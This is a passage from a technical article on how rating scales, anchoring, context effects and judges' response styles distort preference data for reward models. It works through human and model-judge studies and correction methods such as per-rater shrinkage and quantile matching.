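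Overall, the models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. Five of the six models, tested individually, also agreed least on 0–10. The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is much less certain because it was only 0.013 overall. By comparison, lowering Gemini's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced its agreement on the 0–100 scale from 0.784 to 0.704. MT-Bench, the benchmark most like typical preference data, had its best result on the 0–10 scale, though with only 25 items.

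Li and colleagues also checked whether each model scored consistently across the three scales, after converting all scores linearly to a range of 0 to 1. On the full benchmarks, the average ICC was 0.958 for MoralChoice but 0.740 for MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.868 on MT-Bench, while the much smaller Mistral 7B reached only 0.479. These models therefore weren't simply rescaling one internal score to fit the requested range. Some of the inconsistency may be random, however, because the models ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores can vary even on the same scale.

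Judges in the study could give fractional scores on every scale, so a judge who wanted to record 74% of the maximum could write 3.7, 7.4 or 74. The study therefore doesn't show that six levels are better than 101. It changed the range of numbers, which can affect ratings even when the number of levels is fixed. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes an experiment in which people rated their success on a ladder. When the steps were numbered from 0 to 10, 63% of people chose one in the upper part, compared with 85% when the same steps were numbered from −5 to 5.

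Close agreement between people and models does not show that the steps on a rating scale are equal. If both gave very high scores sparingly, for example, they could agree almost perfectly even though a one-point increase near the top represented a larger improvement than one in the middle.

### Finer labels and the "wisdom of the crowd"

There is also a theoretical argument for finer labels in graded comparisons. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) represent each label by a number $Z$ from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the first response is certainly better and 0.5 is a tie. Their central assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that for every pair of responses

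$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The right side is the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 70% of people prefer it, the labels for that pair must average 0.7. Binary labels from randomly chosen people meet this condition automatically, because 70% of them are 1 and the rest are 0. With finer labels, individual judges can be wrong as long as their errors cancel, which is why the paper's subtitle refers to the wisdom of the crowd.

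The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Any set of labels that meets the condition therefore leads to the same best reward, given unlimited data. Finer labels help when data are limited, because they can vary less around the average. The next table gives possible labels for a pair in which 70% of people prefer the first response.

| Levels available | Labels that average 0.7 | Variance |
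|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 70% are 1, 30% are 0 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% are 1, 60% are 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | Two thirds are 0.8, one third are 0.5 | 0.02 |

In this example, a single label from the five-level scale is about as precise as the average of ten binary labels. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their condition, finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

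However, this benefit depends on assigning the right number to each rating. Suppose, as in the last row, that two thirds of judges choose "slightly better" and one third choose a tie, but the developer codes "slightly better" as 0.75 instead of 0.8. The labels now average 0.667 instead of 0.7, so the condition fails even though the judges and the order of the labels are the same. Marginal unbiasedness is therefore a cardinal assumption, with population share as the unit.

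Liu and colleagues try to ensure this value by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, although their experiments code it as 0.8. An annotator who follows this definition estimates how many people would agree, not how much better the response is. Combining ratings from many annotators can correct errors that differ from one annotator to the next, but not a tendency they all share, such as underestimating how often other people disagree with them.

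Assigning the wrong value to a rating adds an error that more data can't remove. In the example with 0.75, the average label is off by 0.033. The finer labels still estimate the population share more accurately than the same number of binary labels, up to about 177 judgments of the pair or of similar pairs that the reward model treats alike. With a larger error, the advantage disappears sooner. If only 60% of people prefer a response but every judge calls it "slightly better", coded as 0.75, binary labels are more accurate once there are 11 judgments. Pooling similar pairs can supply that many, so a consistent coding error could still matter.

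The paper's experiments support the theory, but Liu and colleagues simulated the labels with an existing reward model, so the theory's assumption of marginal unbiasedness held by construction. Reward models trained on finer labels did better, both on data like the training data and on different data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. These results show that less noisy labels improve reward learning when their numerical values are correct, but they can't show whether human annotators or model judges produce such labels.

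A developer could test this condition by asking one group of people to give graded labels to pairs of responses and another group to choose between the responses in each pair. If the condition holds, the average label for each pair should match the share of the second group that chose the first response. The test would need many people per pair, but only for a sample of the data.

Coding a tie as 0.5 makes the soft-label loss pull the two rewards together, which is correct if people would split evenly between the responses. But rounding can also produce ties, as it did for the responses of quality 3.4 and 2.6, and most people might prefer the first of those. HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal scores, so labeling every tie 0.5 would train the reward model to ignore differences that people can see.

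## How do anchors and context move a rating?

A judge can give the same response different ratings depending on what else the judge has recently seen. Extra levels and well-chosen codes don't prevent this. The influence may come from a number already in view, the item rated just before, or the whole batch. When context shifts two ratings by the same amount, the effect cancels in a loss that compares them. But judges often see two responses in different contexts, and then part of the gap between the scores comes from the contexts.

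### Numbers the judge has already seen

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a starting value, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

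People can also produce their own anchors. Two groups of students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence began with 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 when it began with 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little. A judge might likewise settle on a score after the opening paragraph of a response and adjust it too little after reading the rest.

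These were estimates of facts, and people in the wheel experiment had to compare the anchor with the quantity before answering. Judges don't normally make that kind of comparison with earlier scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ratings.

### The item rated just before

The previous item can pull a rating towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or push it away, which they call contrast. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, found assimilation in a real English exam in China, where 88 raters gave 146,727 scores on a 20-point scale. They counted how many of a rater's last nine scores were high (16 or more). After allowing for the student's other English results, an essay that followed nine high scores got about 1.8 points more than one that followed none. Such runs were rare. The more common difference, four high scores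 rather than one, added 0.59 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

Raters received essays at random, so runs of good essays can't explain the pattern. But a rater who became more lenient for an hour would produce a similar pattern. The estimated effect ranged from almost nothing for some raters to 4.5 points for others.

Earlier experiments on essay marking mostly found contrast. In one, college students gave mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude from previous research that assimilation is more likely when items are similar, when judges are confident, or when judges lack the energy to compare items carefully. Annotators on long shifts may well lack that energy, but responses to different prompts vary more than essays on one topic, which would make assimilation less likely.

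A rating can be pulled towards the previous rating and pushed away from the quality of the previous item at the same time. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people's ratings of facial attractiveness rose by 0.21 points for every point by which their previous rating was above average, but a more attractive previous face itself lowered the new rating. Feedback after each rating weakened the pull towards the previous rating.

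### From smaller margins to reversed pairs

Suppose a judge moves each score 30% of the way towards the one before it, and two responses deserve 8 and 4. If the judge rates the better response first, it gets 8 and the other gets 4 + 0.3 × (8 − 4) = 5.2, so the margin falls from 4 to 2.8. In the opposite order the scores are 4 and 6.8. The margin is again 2.8, but the average score is 5.4 instead of 6.6, so the order affects regression on the scores but not the margin. If the judge instead moved the second score away from the first by 30% of the gap, the first order would produce scores of 8 and 2.8, and the margin would grow to 5.2.

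With a 30% pull, the better response in such a pair always keeps the higher score, but it can get the lower one when the scores come from separate batches. Suppose response A deserves 6 and follows a response that scored 2, while response B deserves 5 and follows one that scored 9. A then gets 4.8 and B gets 6.2. A developer who pairs them would record B as chosen with a margin of 1.4, although A is better by 1.

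Writing $a$ and $b$ for the scores that A and B deserve, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the scores given just before them, the recorded gap is

$$0.7\,(a-b)+0.3\,(p_a-p_b).$$

The order of A and B flips when the response before B scored higher than the one before A by more than 2.33 times the true gap between A and B. Training only on which score is higher would not help then, because the scores have the wrong order as well as the wrong gap.

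Randomising the order helps if each response has many ratings. The average rating then approaches 70% of the deserved score plus 30% of the overall mean, which is only a linear rescaling of the deserved score. With three ratings per response, which is common in preference data, a single rating made just after a very good or very bad response can still move the average noticeably.

### Range and rank within a batch

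A rating can also depend on all the items a judge has seen. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which treats a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range of items and its rank among them. For item $i$ with quality $x_i$ in a set of $n$ items, the judgment is

$$J_i = wR_i+(1-w)F_i,\qquad R_i=\frac{x_i-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},\qquad F_i=\frac{\text{rank}_i-1}{n-1}.$$

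The lowest item has rank 1, and $J_i$ runs from 0 to 1. The weight $w$ is often about 0.5 in experiments. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* lists support for the theory from judgments of sweetness, tips, wages and personalities, and *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction with their courses.

The next table uses $w = 0.5$ and converts $J_i$ to a scale from 1 to 5. Each batch has five responses with qualities from 2 to 10, but most responses are weak in one batch and strong in the other.

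| Quality | Rating in the weak batch | Rating in the strong batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | Not in batch |
| 4 | 2.50 | Not in batch |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | Not in batch | 3.50 |
| 9 | Not in batch | 4.25 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A response of quality 6 gets a rating of 3.5 in the weak batch and 2.5 in the strong one. The margin between it and a response of quality 10 is 1.5 in the weak batch and 2.5 in the strong one, though the quality of both responses is unchanged. Within the weak batch, going from quality 3 to 4 adds 0.75 to the rating, while going from 6 to 10 adds only 1.5. If the theory is right, judges spread their ratings out where many responses are close in quality, so the spacing of a rating scale depends partly on the batch. The ratings still order the responses correctly within each batch.

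Judges may settle into a way of using the categories early. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort whole numbers, shown one at a time, into five ordered categories. The numbers came from flat, bell-shaped or skewed distributions with different ranges. After five numbers, people already used the categories differently for different distributions. Across people and distributions, the correlation between a category's count after five numbers and its count after 30 was 0.38 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since the later count includes the first five numbers. The screen also displayed the running average and count for each category, which annotators don't normally see.

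Comparing ratings from different judges can put items in the wrong order. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum (1999), one group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group rated 221. The mean ratings were 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum argued that people compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the result to the 1–10 response scale and the instructions. On either explanation, the two groups' ratings don't share a common scale. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* similarly argues that ratings of moral wrongness are meaningful only relative to a context.

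### Prior scores shown to model judges

When a model judge scores each response in a fresh prompt, earlier items can't influence its rating. But some systems leave earlier scores in the prompt, for example when a model revises an answer until a judge accepts it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The prompt contained either no history, a note that the answer was a revision, or that note with an attempt number and a prior score. They presented the prior score as genuine but drew it at random from 0 to 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer.

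The table compares the full block with no history. Cohen's *d* expresses the change in score in standard deviations.

| Model | Change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
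| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The average drop across models was about 0.3 points for factual questions, summaries and creative writing, but 0.05 for code review.

The value of the prior score mattered less consistently. On one creative-writing task, adding the block with the prior score raised GPT-4.1's probability of giving a score that began with 4 instead of 5 from 7% to almost 100%, and it hardly mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27.

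The creative-writing result looks more like a penalty for work that seems to have failed before than a pull towards a particular number. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because every prior score was below the acceptance mark and the block also added an attempt number. Tests with high prior scores, or with an irrelevant number in the same place, would help separate them.

The shift distorts preference data most when only one response in a pair is scored with a history. Suppose a developer has GPT-4.1 score a draft without history, then score the revision with the draft's score still in the prompt. If the revision is really 0.3 points better, a shift of −0.41 would make it look 0.11 points worse.

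Prompt instructions did not reliably reduce the effect. On the summarisation task, the history block lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with neither instruction, by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, and by 0.46 when it warned the model to ignore the history. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 rechecked 219 messaging-campaign items that another classifier had labelled correctly. A wrong earlier label in the prompt cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was there. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where possible.

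Other details of the prompt can change a model's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores shift with the order of the rubric's levels, the symbols that name them and the reference answer. It recommends listing the levels from best to worst or naming them with letters or Roman numerals.

### The same request in different words

People can also rate the same content differently when only the wording changes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered to mean the same thing, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is more than one level on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's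 boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The 16.7% is a rough figure because it comes from only three pairs, and it depends on the researchers' view of what counts as equivalent. They used a fairly loose text-similarity threshold to find candidates. An annotator who knows little about reactors could reasonably read the second request as ordinary engineering. But differences in wording can't explain some of their other examples. In a second dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

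Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased and not just random noise. But an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the correlation.

Even random instability affects margins. A developer who builds pairs from scores labels the higher-scored response as chosen, so the margin is never negative. If two responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average margin is 11.3 points. The errors favour each response equally often, but every such pair still enters training with a margin that reflects no difference in quality.

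### Drift across annotation batches

The context of a judgment also changes during a data-collection project. Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 batches and used improved versions of the model to generate responses for later batches. The share of "significantly better" labels fell over time, while the share of "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply. Meta attributes this to better models more often producing two equally good responses, which made choosing harder. But annotators also moved from simple prompts to more complex ones, and new annotators joined.

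Using a fixed margin assumes that "significantly better" meant the same difference in quality throughout. We can't tell from the falling share alone whether it did. Suppose quality differences between paired responses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in an early batch, and annotators use the label for differences above 6, or 40% of pairs. In a later batch, the differences run only from 0 to 8. If annotators keep the threshold at 6, the share falls to 25%. If they adjust fully to the new range, the threshold drops to 4.8 and the share stays at 40%. If they adjust halfway, the threshold drops to 5.4 and the share falls to 32.5%.

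The fall in Llama 2's data therefore counts against full adjustment, but it fits both a fixed threshold and a partly adjusted one. With the halfway threshold, annotators would call a difference of 5.7 "better" in the early batch and "significantly better" in the later one. Under the larger set of margins Meta tried, the margin for that difference would rise from 2 to 3. Annotators who joined late might adjust the most, because they never saw the early pairs. The last three batches also supply 45% of the 1.4 million comparisons.

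To check whether the annotators' threshold for a strong label has moved, a developer could mix some pairs from early batches into later ones without telling them. If those pairs get stronger labels the second time, the threshold has probably dropped, and a margin of 3 in the last batch stands for a smaller difference in quality than it does in the first.

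## What happens when judges use the same scale differently?

Two judges who see the same responses in the same order may still turn the same opinion into different numbers. One might give 1s and 5s freely, while the other rarely goes outside 2 to 4. Psychologists call these habits response styles, and *Validity of Three IRT Models* describes four main ones. People with an extreme style prefer the ends of the scale, and people with a midpoint style prefer the middle category. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with statements regardless of content, and people with a disacquiescent style tend to disagree.

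The extreme and midpoint styles apply directly to ratings of responses. A midpoint style needs a middle category, as *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* points out, so it can affect a helpfulness score from 0 to 4 but not a graded comparison with no tie option. Acquiescence matters mainly in agree/disagree surveys, because a judge scoring a response from 1 to 5 has no statement to agree with. It could still affect a judge answering yes or no to "Is this response good?". In ordinary scoring, the nearest equivalent is leniency, the habit of giving everything a high score.

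A simple model shows what each habit does to training data. Suppose judge $j$ gives a response of quality $q$ the score

$$s = a_j\,q + b_j.$$

Suppose judge $j$ gives a response of quality $q$ the score $a_jq+b_j$. The slope $a_j$ is large for a judge who tends to give extreme scores, and the offset $b_j$ is large for a lenient judge. If the same judge scores two responses, the scores differ by $a_j(q_1-q_2)$, so leniency cancels but a large slope widens every margin. Both the slope and the offset affect the result in regression on the scores, or in pairs built from two judges' scores.

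### How much people differ

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, measured five response styles in large, representative samples of consumers from 11 EU countries. They found that the effect of response styles on average scores depended on how many questions had reversed wording and how far the average was from the scale's midpoint. Reversed wording reduces the effect because agreeing with everything then raises some scores and lowers others. Distance from the midpoint matters because an extreme style stretches scores away from the middle. For example, a judge who stretches distances from a midpoint of 3 by 50% turns a 4 into a 4.5 but leaves a 3 unchanged. Such a judge looks lenient when most responses are good and harsh when most are bad.

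Response styles can also make unrelated answers look related. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report in *Response Styles in Survey Research* that, in Baumgartner and Steenkamp's data, the correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after correction for response styles, and the correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Similarly, when one annotator scores a response for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a habit that affects all three scores could make the attributes look more closely related than they are.

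Response styles seem to last. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study that found all four main styles stable over a year and another that found acquiescence stable over four years. In most research, less educated people show stronger response styles, but findings conflict on age and gender. People who answer in a second language use the ends of the scale less and the midpoint more, which could matter for annotators who rate English text but speak another language at home.

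Response styles also differ between countries. *Clusters of cultures* reports that acquiescence is higher in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* notes that Americans may choose endpoints more often than Japanese respondents do. But Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) point out in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* that response styles also vary with the form of the question. Findings from consumer surveys therefore may not carry over to judging chatbot responses.

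Group membership plays a smaller role in preference data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. People used the scale differently, but of six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English), only gender had a statistically significant relationship with either the slope or the offset, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

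### Extreme judges get more influence

Suppose two annotators feel equally strongly about a pair of responses but disagree about which is better. The first gives response A a 5 and response B a 1, while the second gives A a 2 and B a 4. If their judgments are treated as binary labels, the responses tie. If the scores are averaged, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5, so A comes out a point ahead only because the first annotator habitually uses more of the scale.

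The size of the advantage depends on the loss. The target probabilities in the last row come from the logistic function of half the score difference.

| Use of the scores | Lead of response A | Change in policy odds at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 0 | None |
| Regression on the scores | 1.00 | × 2.7 |
| Margins of 4 and 2 | 1.00 | × 2.7 |
| Weights of 4 and 2 | 0.69 | × 2.0 |
| Target probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73 | 0.30 | × 1.4 |

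With regression or weights, one annotator who scores a pair 5 and 1 balances two who prefer the other response and score it 4 to 2. If 40% of annotators give A a 5 and B a 1, while 60% give A a 2 and B a 4, A gets the higher average, 3.2 against 2.8. With these scores, the group that uses the ends of the scale outvotes the other whenever it makes up more than a third of the annotators. With margins of 4 and 2, the majority still wins, and B's learned reward is 1.32 higher than A's, compared with 0.41 higher for binary labels.

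Whether this happens to real groups depends on how closely response style follows group membership. The survey research suggests it could, but the PRISM result suggests the extra influence would go mostly to individuals scattered across groups. Even then, a few annotators who each rate thousands of responses could have a noticeable effect on a reward model.

### Model judges crowd their scores together

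A single model judge with a fixed prompt avoids this weighting problem because it applies one scoring style to every response, but that style can still hide differences between responses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 model judges to score the responses to 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, using scales of 1–5 and 1–10. The judges saw one response at a time, with no reference answer. On the 1–10 scale, preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8.

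The scores are close together as well as high, so many pairs tie. The ties are a problem for a loss that compares responses, though high scores alone would not be. The next table shows how often four of the judges ordered a pair as GPT-4 did, tied it, or reversed GPT-4's order.

| Judge | Same, 1–5 | Tied, 1–5 | Reversed, 1–5 | Same, 1–10 | Tied, 1–10 | Reversed, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
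| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene-1 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties, but this helps only when the judge breaks them correctly. For Llama 3 70B, ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, while agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 points and reversals by 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell by 35.2 points, but agreement and reversals rose by almost the same amount, so the extra levels were no more informative than breaking the ties at random.

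The judges were also inconsistent. Girrbach and colleagues drew ten scores for each response at a temperature of 0.7. Even for the most stable judges, only 70–80% of scores matched the most common score for that response, and for some judges only 40–50% did. When most scores fall within two or three levels, a random change of one level can easily reverse the ranking of a pair.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each, can separate tied responses. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, the response gets 8.4. A response with an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9 gets 8.2, although the most likely score for both is 8. Girrbach and colleagues found that these averages matched or improved on ordinary ten-point scores in ordering pairs, with gains of up to five percentage points for judges that followed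 the prompt well. Averaging still treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 8 to 9.

Researchers also asked models whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. These scores also ordered pairs of responses well, but they correlated much less with ratings from people and GPT-4 because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The order of the scores was therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them.

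### Avoiding the ends in clinical scoring

Model judges don't always favour high scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models rate drawings from a screening task for cognitive impairment, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings spread almost evenly over the six scores and gave the models the full rubric.

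All the models tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on true 0s only from 35% to 41%. The medical language in the prompt might have been making the model cautious, but removing it made the scores worse overall.

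Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a scoring habit rather than a failure to see the differences, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 drawings that deserved a 5, and a judge who was merely reluctant to use the top score should still use it more often for the best drawings. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had real trouble telling 4s from 5s. The evidence for a habit is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 but to only two that deserved a 1.

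If a judge merely uses a narrow range, stretching the scores can restore the distances between them, but no renumbering can separate good work from excellent work when the judge gives both the same score.

### Compressed answers to surveys

Researchers have also studied response styles by having models fill in questionnaires as a person with a given profile. This is a different task from judging someone else's work.

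In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, asked them 68 questions about work, and compared their answers with those of 263 people. The models chose endpoints an average of 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. A typical model's answers for one person had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for a real person. The models' acquiescence was close to the human level.

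A follow-up by the same researchers, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), suggests that part of the compression comes from reducing a prediction to one number. The researchers tested 14 models that return a probability for every point on the scale. Averaging these probabilities over respondents came much closer to the spread of human answers than rounding each prediction to a single answer did. The interface also affected acquiescence. GPT-6 Luna agreed 0.53 standard deviations more than people did when it answered in text, and 1.48 more when it returned probabilities.

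Models can also favour the middle of a scale without a profile. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models questions from the European Social Survey and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer at the midpoint. Together with the high scores that Girrbach and colleagues found, this suggests that a model's response style depends on the task. A developer therefore can't use a model's questionnaire answers to predict how it will score responses.

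### Standardising each judge's scores

The simplest correction for response style is to standardise each judge's scores separately. A developer takes all of a judge's scores, subtracts their mean $m_j$ and divides by their standard deviation $d_j$:

$$z = \frac{s - m_j}{d_j}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes leniency, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in how widely judges spread their scores. In the earlier example, suppose the standard deviation is 1.6 for the first annotator's scores and 0.8 for the second's. Their gaps of 4 and 2 both become 2.5, so the pair is tied again.

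Standardising requires enough scores from each judge. With only six normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 30%, so two judges who use the scale in the same way could easily get quite different corrections. Standardising is also a linear rescaling, so any unequal steps between rating levels remain unequal.

### Shrinking the correction when data are thin

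Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), makes a smaller correction when there is less evidence about a judge. It has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each person, fit a straight line that predicts that person's scores from the reward model's outputs. This gives an estimated slope and offset.
3. Move each estimate towards the population average, and move it further if it is less certain.

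For the slope, the third step uses

$$\hat a_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat a_j + (1-\omega_j)\,a_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between people and $V_j$ is the error variance of person $j$'s estimate. Suppose the average slope is 5, $\tau^2$ is 4 and one person's estimated slope is 9. If $V_j$ is also 4, the weight $\omega_j$ is 0.5 and the slope becomes 7. If the person has rated enough responses to bring $V_j$ down to 1, the weight is 0.8 and the slope becomes 8.2. The offset gets the same treatment.

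Raj measured how well each version predicted PRISM scores left out of the fitting. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. It began to help once a person had given five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the single line. But shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of people. It also pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which could hide the views of minorities if they gave few ratings.

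Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. That is discouraging for margin-based losses, because when one person scores both responses, the offset cancels and only the slope affects the margin. A straight-line correction with a positive slope also can't change which of the two responses scores higher, so the accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without it.

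Raj also relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards, then trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral 7B and, in a single run, by 8.8 for Llama 3 8B. But the correction doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses for any one person, so much of this gain may come from replacing people's labels with the reward model's. Relabelling with uncorrected rewards would show how much the correction adds.

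Two other results limit how useful PEBS is for handling response style. First, according to Raj, the slopes in PRISM mostly reflect differences in values, not noise in the ratings. Someone who dislikes what the reward model favours gets a low slope, however widely they spread their scores. Second, PEBS reduced error by only 0.5% on MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the gap to the method's assumption that variation is normally distributed, which suits scores from 0 to 100 better than a small set of labels.

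### Matching a judge's scores to human ones

Quantile matching corrects a model judge without assuming a straight line. It replaces each score with the human score at the same position in the ranking. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, a 4 becomes the human score that 60% of human scores don't exceed. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write this as

$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(s)\big),$$

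where $F_J(s)$ is the share of the judge's scores at or below $s$ and $F_H$ is the same for people. In the next example, the judge is generous and people are stricter.

| Score | Judge, share at or below | People, share at or below | Judge's score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | Not used |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 85% | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The judge's step from 4 to 5 is now worth two points. A linear rescaling couldn't do this while keeping the other steps at one point. The corrected scores still don't match people's ratings perfectly, because they contain no 4s. The correction gives the same score to every response that the judge scored 5, even though people would have given some of them a 4.

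Subasic and colleagues tested quantile matching on five datasets with five-point scales, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. The median error, the average distance from the human score, fell by 31% to 0.53 points. Another method, which adjusts the judge's scores using a few human-scored examples, had a slightly lower error of 0.52. But quantile matching reproduced the spread of human scores better and ranked first overall. It also needs little data. Across the incremental methods, stopping after 200 labelled examples typically gave scores only 5–6% worse than the best point in the run.

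No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own rubric, so a single correction has to cover many different relationships between the judge's scores and human scores. Correction also did not change the order of responses, and the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after.

The correction spaces the judge's scores more like human scores, which helps a developer who wants to train on a mix of human and model ratings. It doesn't make the steps between scores equal, because it copies any unequal steps in the human ratings.

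### Habit or better responses?

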